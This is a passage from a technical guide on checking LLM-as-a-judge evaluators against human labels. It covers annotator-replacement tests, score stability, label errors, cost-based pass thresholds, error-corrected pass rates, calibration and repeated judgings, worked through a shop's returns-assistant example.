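People make mistakes too, so a judge with a kappa of 0.65 might be worse than another member of staff or just as good. The alternative annotator test, which Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed, compares the judge with each labeller in turn:

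1. At least three people and the judge label the same outputs.
2. The tester sets aside one person's labels, say Ana's. For each output, the tester works out what share of the remaining people agree with Ana and what share agree with the judge. For numeric scores, the test uses the distance from the other people's scores instead.
3. The tester counts how often the judge does at least as well as Ana, and how often Ana does at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
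4. A one-sided t-test checks whether the judge's share is greater than Ana's share minus an allowance, ε.
5. The tester repeats this for every person and corrects the results for the number of tests. If the judge wins against at least half of the people, it passes.

The allowance, ε, reflects the lower cost of a judge model. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained labellers and 0.1 for crowd workers. Suppose that on 100 replies the judge is closer to the others six times, Ana is closer eight times, and they tie on the remaining 86. The judge's share is 0.92 and Ana's is 0.94. The judge wins easily with an allowance of 0.2 (t = −4.8) but wouldn't win with no allowance. The result can depend heavily on the allowance, so a team that worries about false passes might reasonably choose a value below 0.2.

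Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten datasets with six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Only four of the models could handle images. The table shows how many passed when the prompt contained no examples.

| Task | People | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Star ratings implied by restaurant reviews | 10 crowd workers | 6 of 6 |
| Sentiment about aspects of a restaurant | 10 crowd workers | 5 of 6 |
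| Framing of climate articles | 4 trained labellers | 5 of 6 |
| Features of skin lesions in images | 6 trained labellers | 2 of 4 |
| Relationship between two associated words | 8 crowd workers | 2 of 6 |
| Emotional support for queer teenagers | 4 experts | 2 of 6 |
| Quality of prompts | 13 trained labellers | 2 of 6 |
| Descriptions of tangram shapes | 50 crowd workers | 1 of 4 |
| Choice between two chatbot conversations | 3 experts | 0 of 6 |
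| Quality of news summaries (SummEval) | 3 experts | 0 of 6 |

The SummEval result is the most relevant to G-Eval. GPT-4o's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.54 with the experts' scores, similar to the correlations that made G-Eval well known, but GPT-4o didn't win against any of the three experts. In repeated trials with 100 items, adding four worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4o-mini's average winning rate from 0 to 0.77, probably because the examples showed how the experts used the scale. A team whose judge ranks replies well but scores them differently from people could also try adding examples.

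The test doesn't need many labels. With an allowance of 0.2, the best model on each dataset usually passed with fewer than 100 items, if it passed at all. With 0.1, it typically needed 100 to 150.

A pass means that the judge is about as good as one more person from the same group of labellers. This is a weak result if the labellers are careless, so Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to report who the labellers are and how well they agree. The test also assumes that the outputs are a random sample of the ones the judge will score.

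The basic version of the test can also approve the judge that passes everything. Suppose three people agree perfectly on 100 replies, 95 of them acceptable. The judge matches them on 95 replies, so its share is 0.95 and each person's is 1. The difference of 0.05 is well within the allowance, even with ε at 0.1, so the judge wins against all three people. Calderon and colleagues offer a modification for uneven labels, but checking the false-pass rate before running the test is simpler.

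A newer version, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), largely avoids this problem. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each output, replaces one with the judge's label, and compares agreement in the mixed panel with agreement in the human one, using Krippendorff's alpha. The judge passes if the mixed panel's agreement is statistically no worse, allowing for a 10% increase in disagreement. If three people had an alpha of 0.80 on a set where 5% of outputs fail, replacing one of them with the judge that passes everything would reduce alpha to about 0.38. The test allows a drop of only 0.02, so the judge would fail.

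The new test also doesn't need the same people to label every output, so a shop can have different staff label replies on different days. Each reply still needs at least three labels. In simulations with 100 items, the test accepted 88% of judges that were more accurate than the human labelers and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate.

Omar and colleagues applied the test to 18 models and 20 datasets, and 71 of the 201 combinations passed (35.3%). When they let each model use whichever prompting technique worked best, 95 passed (47.3%). Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one technique. Results depended heavily on the task. Every judge passed on restaurant reviews, but none passed on a dataset about loneliness, where the people's alpha was 0.90 and no mixed panel scored above 0.61. So even in late 2026, a good judge model needs checking on the task it will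 do.

### Repeatable scores that people disagree with

Running a judge several times on the same output tests its repeatability, which is how closely its scores agree. It doesn't test validity, which is how far the scores track the quality they are meant to measure. Developers sometimes trust a judge because its scores match across runs, but a judge could give the 60-day answer the same wrong score of 0.9 every time.

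In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) measured both properties for two small judge models that can run on a local computer. GPT-2, a very small language model, wrote 300 answers to 100 questions. Nine people rated each answer from 0 to 100, and each judge model scored it three times with the same scoring guide.

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with three identical scores | 97.3% | 92.3% |
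| Pearson correlation with people | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average distance from the human score | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average score above or below people's | +23.0 points | +9.5 points |

LLaMA's scores were more repeatable but less accurate. Noise in the human ratings can't explain much of the gap, since the average correlation between pairs of raters was 0.967. That is unusually high (the experts who rated SummEval averaged 0.74), perhaps because many of GPT-2's answers were obviously bad.

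A team could correct for the judges' inflated scores by subtracting points or raising the threshold, but that wouldn't fix the low correlations. On mathematics, LLaMA's correlation with people was only 0.026, so its scores contained almost no information about which answers were better. Both judges are far weaker than current models, and the study provides little evidence about how well a good judge would do. It does show that getting repeatable scores from a judge is no substitute for checking them against human labels.

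Choi and colleagues' study tests a different kind of stability, namely whether a judge's scores survive trivial changes to its prompt. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, borrow a method from educational testing, where statisticians estimate a student's ability separately from the difficulty of the exam. Here each output has a hidden quality θ, and each version of the prompt has its own way of turning quality into scores:

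P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − βₖ)))

The parameter βₖ is the quality at which an output has a 50% chance of scoring k or more, and α describes how sharply the prompt separates outputs above that quality from those below it. If a reworded prompt makes the judge stricter, it raises βₖ without changing the quality of the outputs.

Phase 1 needs no human labels. Choi and colleagues ran each judge with its original prompt and with three variants that contained typos, extra line breaks or synonyms, then calculated two statistics. The coefficient of variation measures how much the spread of quality within each score changes between prompts, and they wanted it below 0.10. Marginal reliability, which they wanted to be at least 0.70, is the share of the variation in estimated quality that reflects real differences between outputs rather than uncertainty in the estimates.

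Seven judges scored the four SummEval qualities with G-Eval, and only 9 of the 28 combinations of judge and quality met both standards. GPT-4o met them on relevance, consistency and fluency but not on coherence, where its coefficient of variation was 0.29. GPT-4o-mini was stable on relevance, with a coefficient of 0.04, but very unstable on consistency, with a coefficient of 0.92, so a team can't assume that a judge that is stable on one quality will be stable on another.

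Phase 2 compares the judge with people, and Choi and colleagues recommend it only for judges that pass phase 1. One measure is the gap in estimated quality between the outputs with the highest and lowest scores. For GPT-4o, on the three qualities where it passed, this gap was 1.55 to 1.89 times as wide as the human gap. The other measure is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average shift that would turn the judge's distribution of quality estimates into the human one.

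The second measure has a serious limitation for pass-or-fail tests because it compares the two distributions as a whole and doesn't match up individual outputs. If the judge swapped its estimates for the reworded answer and the 60-day answer, the Wasserstein distance would stay the same. Phase 1 is more useful to the shop, and a simple version needs no statistical model. The developers can make three trivial edits to the judge's prompt, score the labelled set with each version and count how many verdicts change. If many do, the evaluation steps probably need more detail.

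Google's October 2026 guidance on auditing judges also treats stability and validity as separate checks, as Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*. Google tells teams to score the same output several times and to suspect that the scoring guide is ambiguous if the scores vary widely. Teams should then measure the judge's agreement with experts using a chance-corrected measure, because a lenient judge looks accurate when most outputs are valid. Google also recommends using a separate evaluator for each criterion and running at least two different models on the same output.

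Agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement with people. Tiwari's two judges correlated at 0.531 with each other, well above either one's correlation with the human ratings. Podkopaev (2026), in *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?*, recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated. If two models both miss the wrong time limit because they learned from similar text, the second model's verdict adds almost no information.

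### When people disagree or the label is wrong

A clearer rule settles some disagreements, but others remain because people have different standards. One support worker may find "Sorry, those are past our 30-day limit" polite, while another thinks it needs a warmer apology. If staff split six to four on that reply, it makes little sense to call the judge's verdict right or wrong. It's better to report results on disputed replies separately and calculate error rates from the replies people agree on.

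A pass on the replacement test means little if people disagree about most of the set. Omar and colleagues recommend using their test only when human agreement is at least 0.2, because a judge that answers at random can start to pass when agreement falls below 0.1. A judge can also pass without reflecting a minority view. In their simulations with two groups of labellers, judges that followed the larger group often passed. A company that needs its judge to reflect both groups can run the test separately on each group's labels.

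Human labels can also be wrong when the judge is right. Suppose the shop recently cut its limit from 60 days to 30, and two of its three labellers haven't noticed. They mark the 60-day answer as acceptable, and a judge with the current policy fails it. This would count against the judge under the alternative annotator test. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for pass or fail labels, the best possible judge under their test always gives the majority's answer.

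A few wrong labels can distort the results when failures are rare. Suppose 10 of 200 replies are truly unacceptable, and the labellers mark those 10 and 4 good replies as unacceptable. A perfect judge passes the 4 good replies, so its measured false-pass rate is 4 out of 14, or 29%.

It therefore makes sense to review every disagreement between the judge and the label before concluding that the judge is wrong. The reviewers shouldn't see which verdict came from the judge, since a fluent explanation could sway them. They should also review a sample of cases where the two agree. If they look only at disagreements, every correction they make will favour the judge, and they will never find the replies that both got wrong.

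In the returns example, the policy page can settle most of these disputes. Omar and colleagues had a similar outside standard for one dataset of labelled photographs, where human labels were right 94% of the time on average. Their test passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, and none of the 36 that were less accurate. That is encouraging, but most people can see the correct answer when the photograph shows a cat or a lorry. Tone and empathy have no such outside standard, so the labels can show only whether the judge agrees with the shop's staff about as well as they agree with one another.

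## Setting the pass threshold

Raising the pass threshold catches more unacceptable outputs but also fails more acceptable ones, so a team has to decide which mistake is worse.

### What a score of 0.7 means

The score is an average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. A reply can therefore score 0.7 because the judge gives 7 out of 10 a probability of 100%, or because it gives 10 a probability of 70% and 0 a probability of 30%. In neither case does the score mean that the output has a 70% chance of being correct.

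In the first case, the judge model puts all its probability on a 7, which under the shop's score bands means that the reply reaches the right conclusion but leaves out the time limit. In the second case, the probability is split between the score for a perfect reply and the score for a flat contradiction. The 70% is only the probability that the judge model writes "10", which can be very high even when the reply is wrong.

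To find out how often replies with a given score are acceptable, the developers need their labelled set. Suppose it contains 160 acceptable and 40 unacceptable replies, with these illustrative scores:

| Score | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Share acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 4 | 22 | 15% |
| 0.5 to just under 0.7 | 8 | 10 | 44% |
| 0.7 to just under 0.9 | 44 | 6 | 88% |
| 0.9 or more | 104 | 2 | 98% |

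In this set, 88% of the replies that score between 0.7 and 0.9 are acceptable. That figure depends on the judge and on the share of all replies that are unacceptable, which is 20% here. If only 5% of the shop's live replies were unacceptable, about 97% of those in that range would be acceptable.

### DeepEval's threshold settings

DeepEval sets a default threshold of 0.5 for every metric. Databricks' *DeepEval scorers*, a guide to using these metrics in the testing platform MLflow, sets 0.7 for relevance and 0.8 for agreement with a source in its sample code, without explaining either number. A team should treat all three as placeholders until it has checked them against labels. MLflow converts each score to a "yes" or "no" verdict but also stores the score, which a team needs to try a new threshold on saved results.

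Setting the threshold to `None` puts a metric into score-only mode. DeepEval still records the score and the reason, but the metric gives no verdict and can't fail a test case. This is a good way to start because the developers can score the labelled set before choosing a threshold.

According to DeepEval's G-Eval documentation, strict mode allows only scores of 0 and 1 and overrides any threshold the developer sets. The developer can then adjust the balance between false passes and false fails only by changing how the criterion and evaluation steps define a perfect output.

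A judge that can only pass or fail an output can still be lenient. *AutoRefine* (2026) describes a test of judges on 85 coding tasks, 13 of which were failures. One pass-or-fail judge correctly passed 99% of the good code but caught only 38% of the failures. Strict mode therefore needs the same check against human labels as any other setting.

### Choosing a threshold by cost

Adding up the rows of the earlier table gives the results for three possible thresholds. The last two columns show the weighted error total when a false fail counts as 1 and a false pass counts as 5 or 20.

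| Threshold | Acceptable replies passed | Unacceptable replies passed | False-fail rate | False-pass rate | Cost at 5 to 1 | Cost at 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 156 of 160 | 18 of 40 | 2.5% | 45% | 94 | 364 |
| 0.7 | 148 of 160 | 8 of 40 | 7.5% | 20% | **52** | 172 |
| 0.9 | 104 of 160 | 2 of 40 | 35% | 5% | 66 | **96** |

At a threshold of 0.7, for example, there are 12 false fails and 8 false passes. If a false pass counts 5 times as much as a false fail, the weighted total is 12 + 5 × 8 = 52, the lowest of the three thresholds. If it counts 20 times as much, 0.9 has the lowest total.

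The shop has to estimate the ratio itself. If a developer needs 5 minutes to check a false fail and support staff need 25 minutes to sort out a parcel that a customer shouldn't have posted, the ratio is 5. Counting postage and lost customers might raise it to 20. A rough estimate is often enough. Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 prevents 6 false passes and creates 44 false fails, so it is worthwhile at any ratio above 44/6, or about 7.3.

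The same reasoning applies to a single reply. If a false pass is C times as bad as a false fail, the test should pass a reply only when its chance of being acceptable is above C/(C + 1). That threshold is 83% when C is 5 and 95% when C is 20. Replies that score between 0.7 and 0.9 are acceptable 88% of the time, so they should pass when C is 5 and fail when C is 20.

These costs assume that a fifth of all replies are unacceptable. If the labelled set contains extra failures, as it probably should, the team needs to take the error rates from that set but the share of failures from the replies the test will actually score. If that share is 5%, raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 would prevent between 7 and 8 false passes per 1,000 replies and create about 261 false fails. This would reduce the total cost only if a false pass cost more than about 35 times as much as a false fail, so the shop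 should stay at 0.7 even at a ratio of 20.

Forty failures are also too few to estimate error rates precisely. The false-pass rate at 0.7 is 8 out of 40, or 20%, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 35%. The number of false passes that the higher threshold prevents, 6, is just as uncertain. Allowing for that, the ratio at which 0.9 becomes the better choice on the original mix could be from about 4 to 16. The labelled set therefore can't show whether 0.7 or 0.9 is better at a ratio of 5, though it does favour 0.9 at a ratio of 20. The chosen threshold may also have done well partly by luck, so the team should report error rates from the replies it held back for the final check.

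If every threshold produces too many errors, the team needs a better judge or better evaluation steps. In the *AutoRefine* experiments, calibrating the judge's prompt let it catch more failures while wrongly flagging 5% of the good code. Moving the original judge's threshold caught a similar share of failures but wrongly flagged 20% of the good code.

The threshold can also affect how systems rank. *EverydayBench* (2026) scores AI agents on everyday digital work and counts a run as a pass if it scores at least 85% overall, with no component below 3. Moving the cut-off between 75% and 95% changed the 19 systems' pass rates much more than their ranking. Ranking by average score instead of pass rate moved some systems many places. One was eighth by pass rate but seventeenth by average score, because averages, unlike pass rates, give credit for partly finished work.

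### Correcting a pass rate for the judge's errors

Suppose the shop chooses 0.7 and tests 1,000 new replies, of which 850 pass. The correction from the previous section gives a true rate of (0.85 − 0.20)/(0.925 − 0.20), or about 0.90. The 0.925 is the true-pass rate, the share of acceptable replies that pass (148/160), or 1 minus the false-fail rate. The true rate is higher than the pass rate because the judge fails about 68 good replies and passes only about 20 bad ones.

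Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that allows for the limited number of labels as well as the limited number of tests. Apart from small-sample adjustments, its standard error is

√[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² t(1 − t)/m₁ ] / (t − f)

Here p is the observed pass rate, θ the corrected rate, f the false-pass rate and t the true-pass rate. The suite has n outputs, and the labelled set has m₀ unacceptable and m₁ acceptable outputs. For the shop, the 95% interval runs from about 0.83 to 0.96. Ignoring the judge's errors would give an interval from 0.83 to 0.87, which excludes the best estimate of 0.90. In simulations with 1,000 test outputs and 200 labels, the corrected interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time. The uncorrected interval almost never contained it, except at a few values of the true rate.

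About two-thirds of the uncertainty in the shop's result comes from the 160 acceptable replies. Most of the new replies are acceptable too, so a small error in the estimated true-pass rate affects many of them. Labelling more failures would help the shop choose its threshold but would barely narrow this interval.

The correction allows for a change in the share of unacceptable replies, but it assumes that the human labels are right and that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new replies as on the labelled ones. Those error rates may change after an update. If the assistant's new mistakes are subtler and the judge passes half of the unacceptable replies, the true rate is (0.85 − 0.50)/(0.925 − 0.50), or 0.82, rather than 0.90.

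The formula for the interval also treats every output as independent. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) corrects for this in 65,704 pairs of comments on scientific papers, where pairs from the same paper are related. It gets the interval by drawing whole papers at random and recalculating the result, 10,000 times. A shop that tests several replies to each question should draw whole questions, with all their replies, in the same way.

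#### Comparing two versions

Comparing two systems is riskier, because the judge may be better at spotting one system's mistakes than the other's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compares two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but with Mistral Large as the judge, the uncorrected results put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' results with one shared set of error rates widened this false gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

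The gap between the true-pass and false-pass rates explains what went wrong. It was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so the judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The correction divides by this gap, so a small gap magnifies any error. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points. The shop should therefore label replies from both versions of its assistant before comparing them, and check that the gap is reasonably large for each. These steps may not be enough when the two versions are nearly equal. On mathematics questions, where the gaps looked acceptable and the models differed by only 0.3 points, the shared correction still gave a difference of 8.9 points.

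#### Other ways to use the labels

Prediction-powered inference subtracts the judge's verdicts from the human labels on the labelled set and adds the average difference to the observed pass rate. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that it gives narrower intervals than the error-rate correction when samples are large. The labelled set has to be a random sample of the same kind of replies. In the shop's set, people accepted 80% and the judge passed 78%, so this method would raise 0.85 to 0.87. That is too low if the judge's error rates have stayed the same, because the set contains extra failures.

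If the shop instead labelled 200 randomly chosen new replies, it could use any of the methods below. The illustrative margins come from the published formulas, assuming a true rate of 0.90, judge error rates of 0.7 and another 1,000 replies scored only by the judge.

| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| The 200 human labels alone | ±4.2 points |
| Error-rate correction | ±6.2 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±4.6 points |
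| PPI++, which adjusts how much weight the judge gets | ±3.4 points |

Ignoring the judge altogether beats two of the three corrections. Lee and colleagues similarly tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of chatbot replies, and found none accurate enough for the error-rate correction to beat the same number of human labels. That correction's main advantage is that the shop can reuse old labels for the next suite, provided the judge's error rates haven't changed.

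*Noisy but Valid* (2026) explains how the same arithmetic can convert a limit on unacceptable replies into a limit on the share of replies the judge fails. If the shop will accept 10% unacceptable replies, the judge should fail no more than 0.075 + (0.80 − 0.075) × 0.10, or 14.75%, of all replies. It failed 15% of the 1,000 new replies, so the assistant is almost exactly at the limit.

No correction can make up for a judge that misses most failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge for customer transactions that caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. When such a judge finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be almost anything.

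### The essay-scoring audit

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, August 2026), a large audit, shows how much a fixed threshold depends on the judge's severity. In it, 12 judge models scored 977 human-scored practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1,000.

The most lenient judge averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the most severe averaged 189 points below. Yet all 12 judges had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, so a team that chose its judge by correlation wouldn't have noticed the difference in severity. On four sets of English essays, the judges' averages spanned 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained human raters differed by about 1%.

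Sunkavalli then set a pass mark of 600 and looked at Amazon's Nova Lite, whose scores averaged 148 points below the human scores. Three calibration methods used 100 human-scored essays to convert the judge's scores to the human scale. The percentages in the table are shares of all essays.

| Calibration | False fails | False passes | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 1% | 57% |
| Add the average difference | 10% | 16% | 26% |
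| Also stretch or shrink the scale | 10% | 16% | 26% |
| Match the two sets of percentiles | 14% | 14% | 28% |

Calibration more than halved the errors but raised false passes from 1% to 16%. For every 100 essays, it prevented 46 false fails and added 15 false passes, so the uncalibrated judge was the better choice at this pass mark if a false pass is more than about three times as harmful as a false fail.

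This happened because adding 148 points to every score has the same effect as lowering the pass threshold from 600 to 452. Any conversion that keeps the scores in the same order acts like a change of threshold, so it can't make the judge better at telling good essays from bad ones. A team that has chosen its threshold using labelled outputs has therefore already allowed for the judge's severity and doesn't need to calibrate the scores.

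Calibration to human scores makes more sense when the pass mark is fixed on the human scale, as in an exam, or when a team wants to report average scores. It doesn't take many essays. The typical error (root mean square) averaged 191 points across the judges before calibration. Adding the average difference between human and judge scores reduced it to 167 with 10 essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. Most of the remaining error was disagreement about individual essays. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a similar limit. About 100 human scores were enough to remove a judge's average error of 0.7 points, but giving every output the same average score would also have removed it.

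Even a judge with no average error can give many wrong verdicts. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, the main judge's average score for 45 exam answers was within 0.01 points of the human average on a 100-point scale. Its scores for individual answers were still off by 10.8 points on average, and its agreement with people on pass or fail had a kappa of 0.60.

A judge's severity may also vary with the quality of the text. On the Brazilian essays, the judges averaged 62 points above the human score for the weakest fifth and 216 points below it for the strongest fifth. Some of this difference is an artefact, because the essays with the highest human scores include some that the raters overrated. A better test on the English essays, which had two human scores each, showed the same pattern in two sets out of four and the opposite in one. Where the pattern is real, adding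 the same number of points to every score can't correct it.

The audit has some weaknesses. The Brazilian human scores came from practice websites that gave no information about the raters, the calibration tests weren't part of the original plan, and the judges had to answer within 100 tokens, which left no room to reason first. Still, on one set of English essays with trained raters, uncalibrated judges wrongly failed a median of 66% of all essays, compared with 4% for a second human rater. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the judges should make pass-or-fail decisions unaided, even after calibration.

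### Why a threshold doesn't carry over

A threshold of 0.7 that works for one judge may be much too low for another. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that two judges gave average scores between 7 and 8, apparently out of 10, even to the worse response in each pair, so many of those responses would pass at 0.7. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), which tested judges on research-level mathematics, two GPT-OSS models used most of the 1-to-10 scale, while two Qwen models gave mostly scores near 10. In *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026), which presents a customer-support benchmark, one of five judges gave higher average scores than the other four on every quality.

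Judges that agree with people equally well can also make different kinds of mistakes. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) uses GPT-5.4 as its judge even though Gemini 3.1 Pro had a slightly higher kappa (0.726 against 0.715). GPT-5.4 made about 1.3 false fails for every false pass, while the Gemini and Claude judges made more than 3. The benchmark passes an answer only if it meets every item on a list, so a judge that is too strict on single items would fail far too many answers.

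Scores can differ just as much between versions of the same model. In the essay audit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5, while Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than Nova Lite. Scoring 20 saved essays with both versions was enough to detect four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points, took about 100 essays.

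Changing the criterion can matter even more. *SLMEval* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) used G-Eval to rank models that wrote messages for a to-do list app. Its rankings correlated with people's at 0.41 for daily pep talks but at −0.55 for recommendations about organising tasks. These were older judge models, but when the correlation is negative, raising the threshold tends to reject the outputs people prefer. Typical scores also differ between criteria. On the customer-support benchmark, compliance with safety rules scored higher than any other quality because serious violations were rare, so a single threshold for all the qualities would be much easier to pass on safety.

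The scale affects the judge's scores. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had GPT-5-mini score the same outputs with the same criteria on 13 scales, then converted the results to a 0–100 range. On the other scales, 14.2% of scores differed from those on the 0–5 scale by more than 10 points, and 5.7% by more than 20. Some of this may be ordinary variation between runs. Moving from 0–5 to 0–10 changed 4.8% of scores by more than 10 points on one set of mathematics problems, but 20% on a test of following detailed instructions.

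Unusual scales distorted the scores most. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, the judge gave a 7.0 in more than half of all cases, probably because it is a round number, and a 7.0 there converts to only 80 out of 100. When the judge was told to give the maximum to a fully correct or excellent answer, the share of scores that differed by more than 10 points fell from 64.8% to 3.2% on the mathematics problems, but only from 97.1% to 71.6% on open-ended requests.

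When the shop changes the judge, the evaluation steps or the scale, it can rescore its saved labelled replies and choose a new threshold from the results. If the change alters what counts as acceptable, people have to relabel the affected replies first.

### When to send a score to a person

The shop could use two thresholds instead of one. In the worked example, the test would pass replies that score 0.9 or more, fail those below 0.7 and send the rest to a reviewer, who would see 50 of the 200 replies. If the reviewer judges them all correctly, 2 false passes and 12 false fails remain.

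At a cost ratio of 5, those errors cost as much as 22 false fails, compared with 52 for a single threshold of 0.7. The 50 reviews must therefore cost less than 30 false fails in total, or 0.6 each. At a ratio of 20, the limit is 0.88 each. If a developer looks at every failed reply anyway, a review costs about as much as a false fail, and the second threshold isn't worth having. It makes more sense when a fail has expensive consequences, such as delaying a release.

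A person should read a reply if its score is near the threshold or if the judge is split between a 10 and a 0. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) proposes a more formal rule that uses human labels to set a limit on the judge's uncertainty. When a case is over the limit, the judge searches the web for more information, and if it is still too uncertain, it leaves the case for a person. The rule sets the limit so that, with high confidence, the error rate among the verdicts the judge does give stays below a level the team chooses. That error rate combines false passes and false fails, so a shop that worries mainly about false passes should still count them separately.

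Neither method finds the two unacceptable replies that scored 0.9 or more unless the judge was uncertain about them. Someone has to read a random sample of the high-scoring replies to catch mistakes like these.

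## Repeated runs and release decisions

A judge model may score a reply 0.72 today and 0.69 tomorrow, which turns a pass into a fail if the threshold is 0.70. The assistant may also write a different reply tomorrow, and that one may be wrong. Scoring the same reply several times helps with the judge's variation, but dealing with the assistant's variation requires generating new replies too.

### Variation between outputs and between judgings

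Suppose the developers ask the assistant one question m times and have the judge score each output k times. The variance of the average score is

σ²_output/m + σ²_judge/(mk)

Here σ_judge is the standard deviation of the judge's scores for a single output, and σ_output is the standard deviation between outputs that would remain if each were scored enough times for the judge's variation to average out. Raising m shrinks both terms, but raising k shrinks only the second. The table uses illustrative values of 0.10 for σ_output and 0.04 for σ_judge.

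| Outputs | Judgings of each | Judge calls | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.108 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.102 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0.100 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 0.048 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 0.045 |
| 25 | 1 | 25 | 0.022 |

Judging one reply 100 times hardly helps, because the scores contain no information about the assistant's other replies. For a fixed number of judge calls, scoring new outputs once each is always more precise. A second judging is worth its cost only when producing an output costs more than 2σ²_output/σ²_judge times as much as judging it, or 12.5 times in this example. A support reply probably costs about as much to produce as to judge, but an agent that works on a task for an hour could easily exceed that ratio.

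To estimate the two values, the developers can score one saved reply ten times, then score ten different replies to the same question once each. The variance of the first set estimates σ²_judge and the variance of the second estimates σ²_output + σ²_judge, so subtracting the first from the second gives an estimate of σ²_output. Ten scores give only a rough estimate, and the judge may vary more on some replies than on others, so it helps to repeat the scoring on several saved replies.

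Averaging scores across outputs suits a report on overall quality, but it can hide a failure in a pass-or-fail test. If four replies score 0.9 and a 60-day answer scores 0.1, the average is 0.74, which passes at a threshold of 0.70 even though one customer in five would get the wrong answer. The test should instead average the judge's repeated scores for each output, compare each average with the threshold and count how many outputs pass. Finding occasional errors takes many outputs. If the assistant gives the 60-day answer one time in ten, five replies have a 41% chance of including it, and the developers would need 22 replies for a 90% chance.

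### A score close to the threshold

A saved reply might have scores that average 0.72 over many judgings, with a standard deviation of 0.04, when the pass threshold is 0.70. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the reply passes a single judging about 69% of the time. The average of five judgings has a standard error of 0.04/√5, or about 0.018, so the reply passes about 87% of the time when that average is used.

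Testing tools combine repeats in different ways. Pydantic's evaluation library averages the scores from repeated runs. Vitest, a JavaScript testing tool, has a *repeats* option that fails the whole test if any repetition fails. The pytest-rerunfailures plugin reruns a failed test up to a set number of times, so one lucky pass is enough (*Mark Specific Tests as Flaky*). The next table compares these rules on the 0.72 reply and on one that averages 0.68 and so should fail.

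| Rule | Passes the 0.72 reply | Passes the 0.68 reply |
|---|---|---|
| One judging | 69% | 31% |
| Average of five | 87% | 13% |
| Majority of five | 83% | 17% |
| All five must pass | 16% | 0.3% |
| Any one of five may pass | 99.7% | 84% |

The average does slightly better than the majority vote because it uses how far each score is from the threshold. Rerunning a test until it passes is reasonable when a slow network caused the failure, but here it would let through most replies just below the threshold.

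For its average score to give the right verdict 95% of the time, a reply must be judged about (1.645 × σ_judge/d)² times, where d is the distance between its long-run average and the threshold. That is 11 times for the 0.72 reply, 44 for one that averages 0.71 and once for one that averages 0.77, so it makes sense to judge every reply once and repeat the judging only for those that score near the threshold. The right verdict here is the one given by the judge's own long-run average, which may itself be wrong.

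### How much judges vary in practice

Confident AI calls G-Eval extremely reliable and puts the variation at ±0.02 over 10 or more runs. It doesn't name the judge model, describe the outputs or explain whether ±0.02 is a range, a standard deviation or the error of an average. Two 2026 studies give more detail.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) used 29 tasks from ten categories, each with two responses. Two judge models scored every response 50 times on a scale from 1 to 10 and compared each pair 50 times to choose the better response. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, sampled 200 instances per task, and its judge scored each one 10 times on each measure.

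| | Yagubyan | Dalerci and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Judge model | GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o Mini |
| Temperature | 1.0 | 0 |
| Judgings of each output | 50 | 10 |
| Typical standard deviation for one output, on a 0–1 scale | about 0.06 | 0.043 to 0.054 |

If Confident AI's 0.02 is a standard deviation for single outputs, both figures are at least twice as large. If it refers to an average of ten scores, it fits well, since 0.06/√10 is 0.019. A developer who sees one score of 0.72 should assume the wider spread until the team has measured its own judge. Neither study used G-Eval's weighted scores, which may vary less than scores the judge writes out, and their judge models are older than those most teams would choose now.

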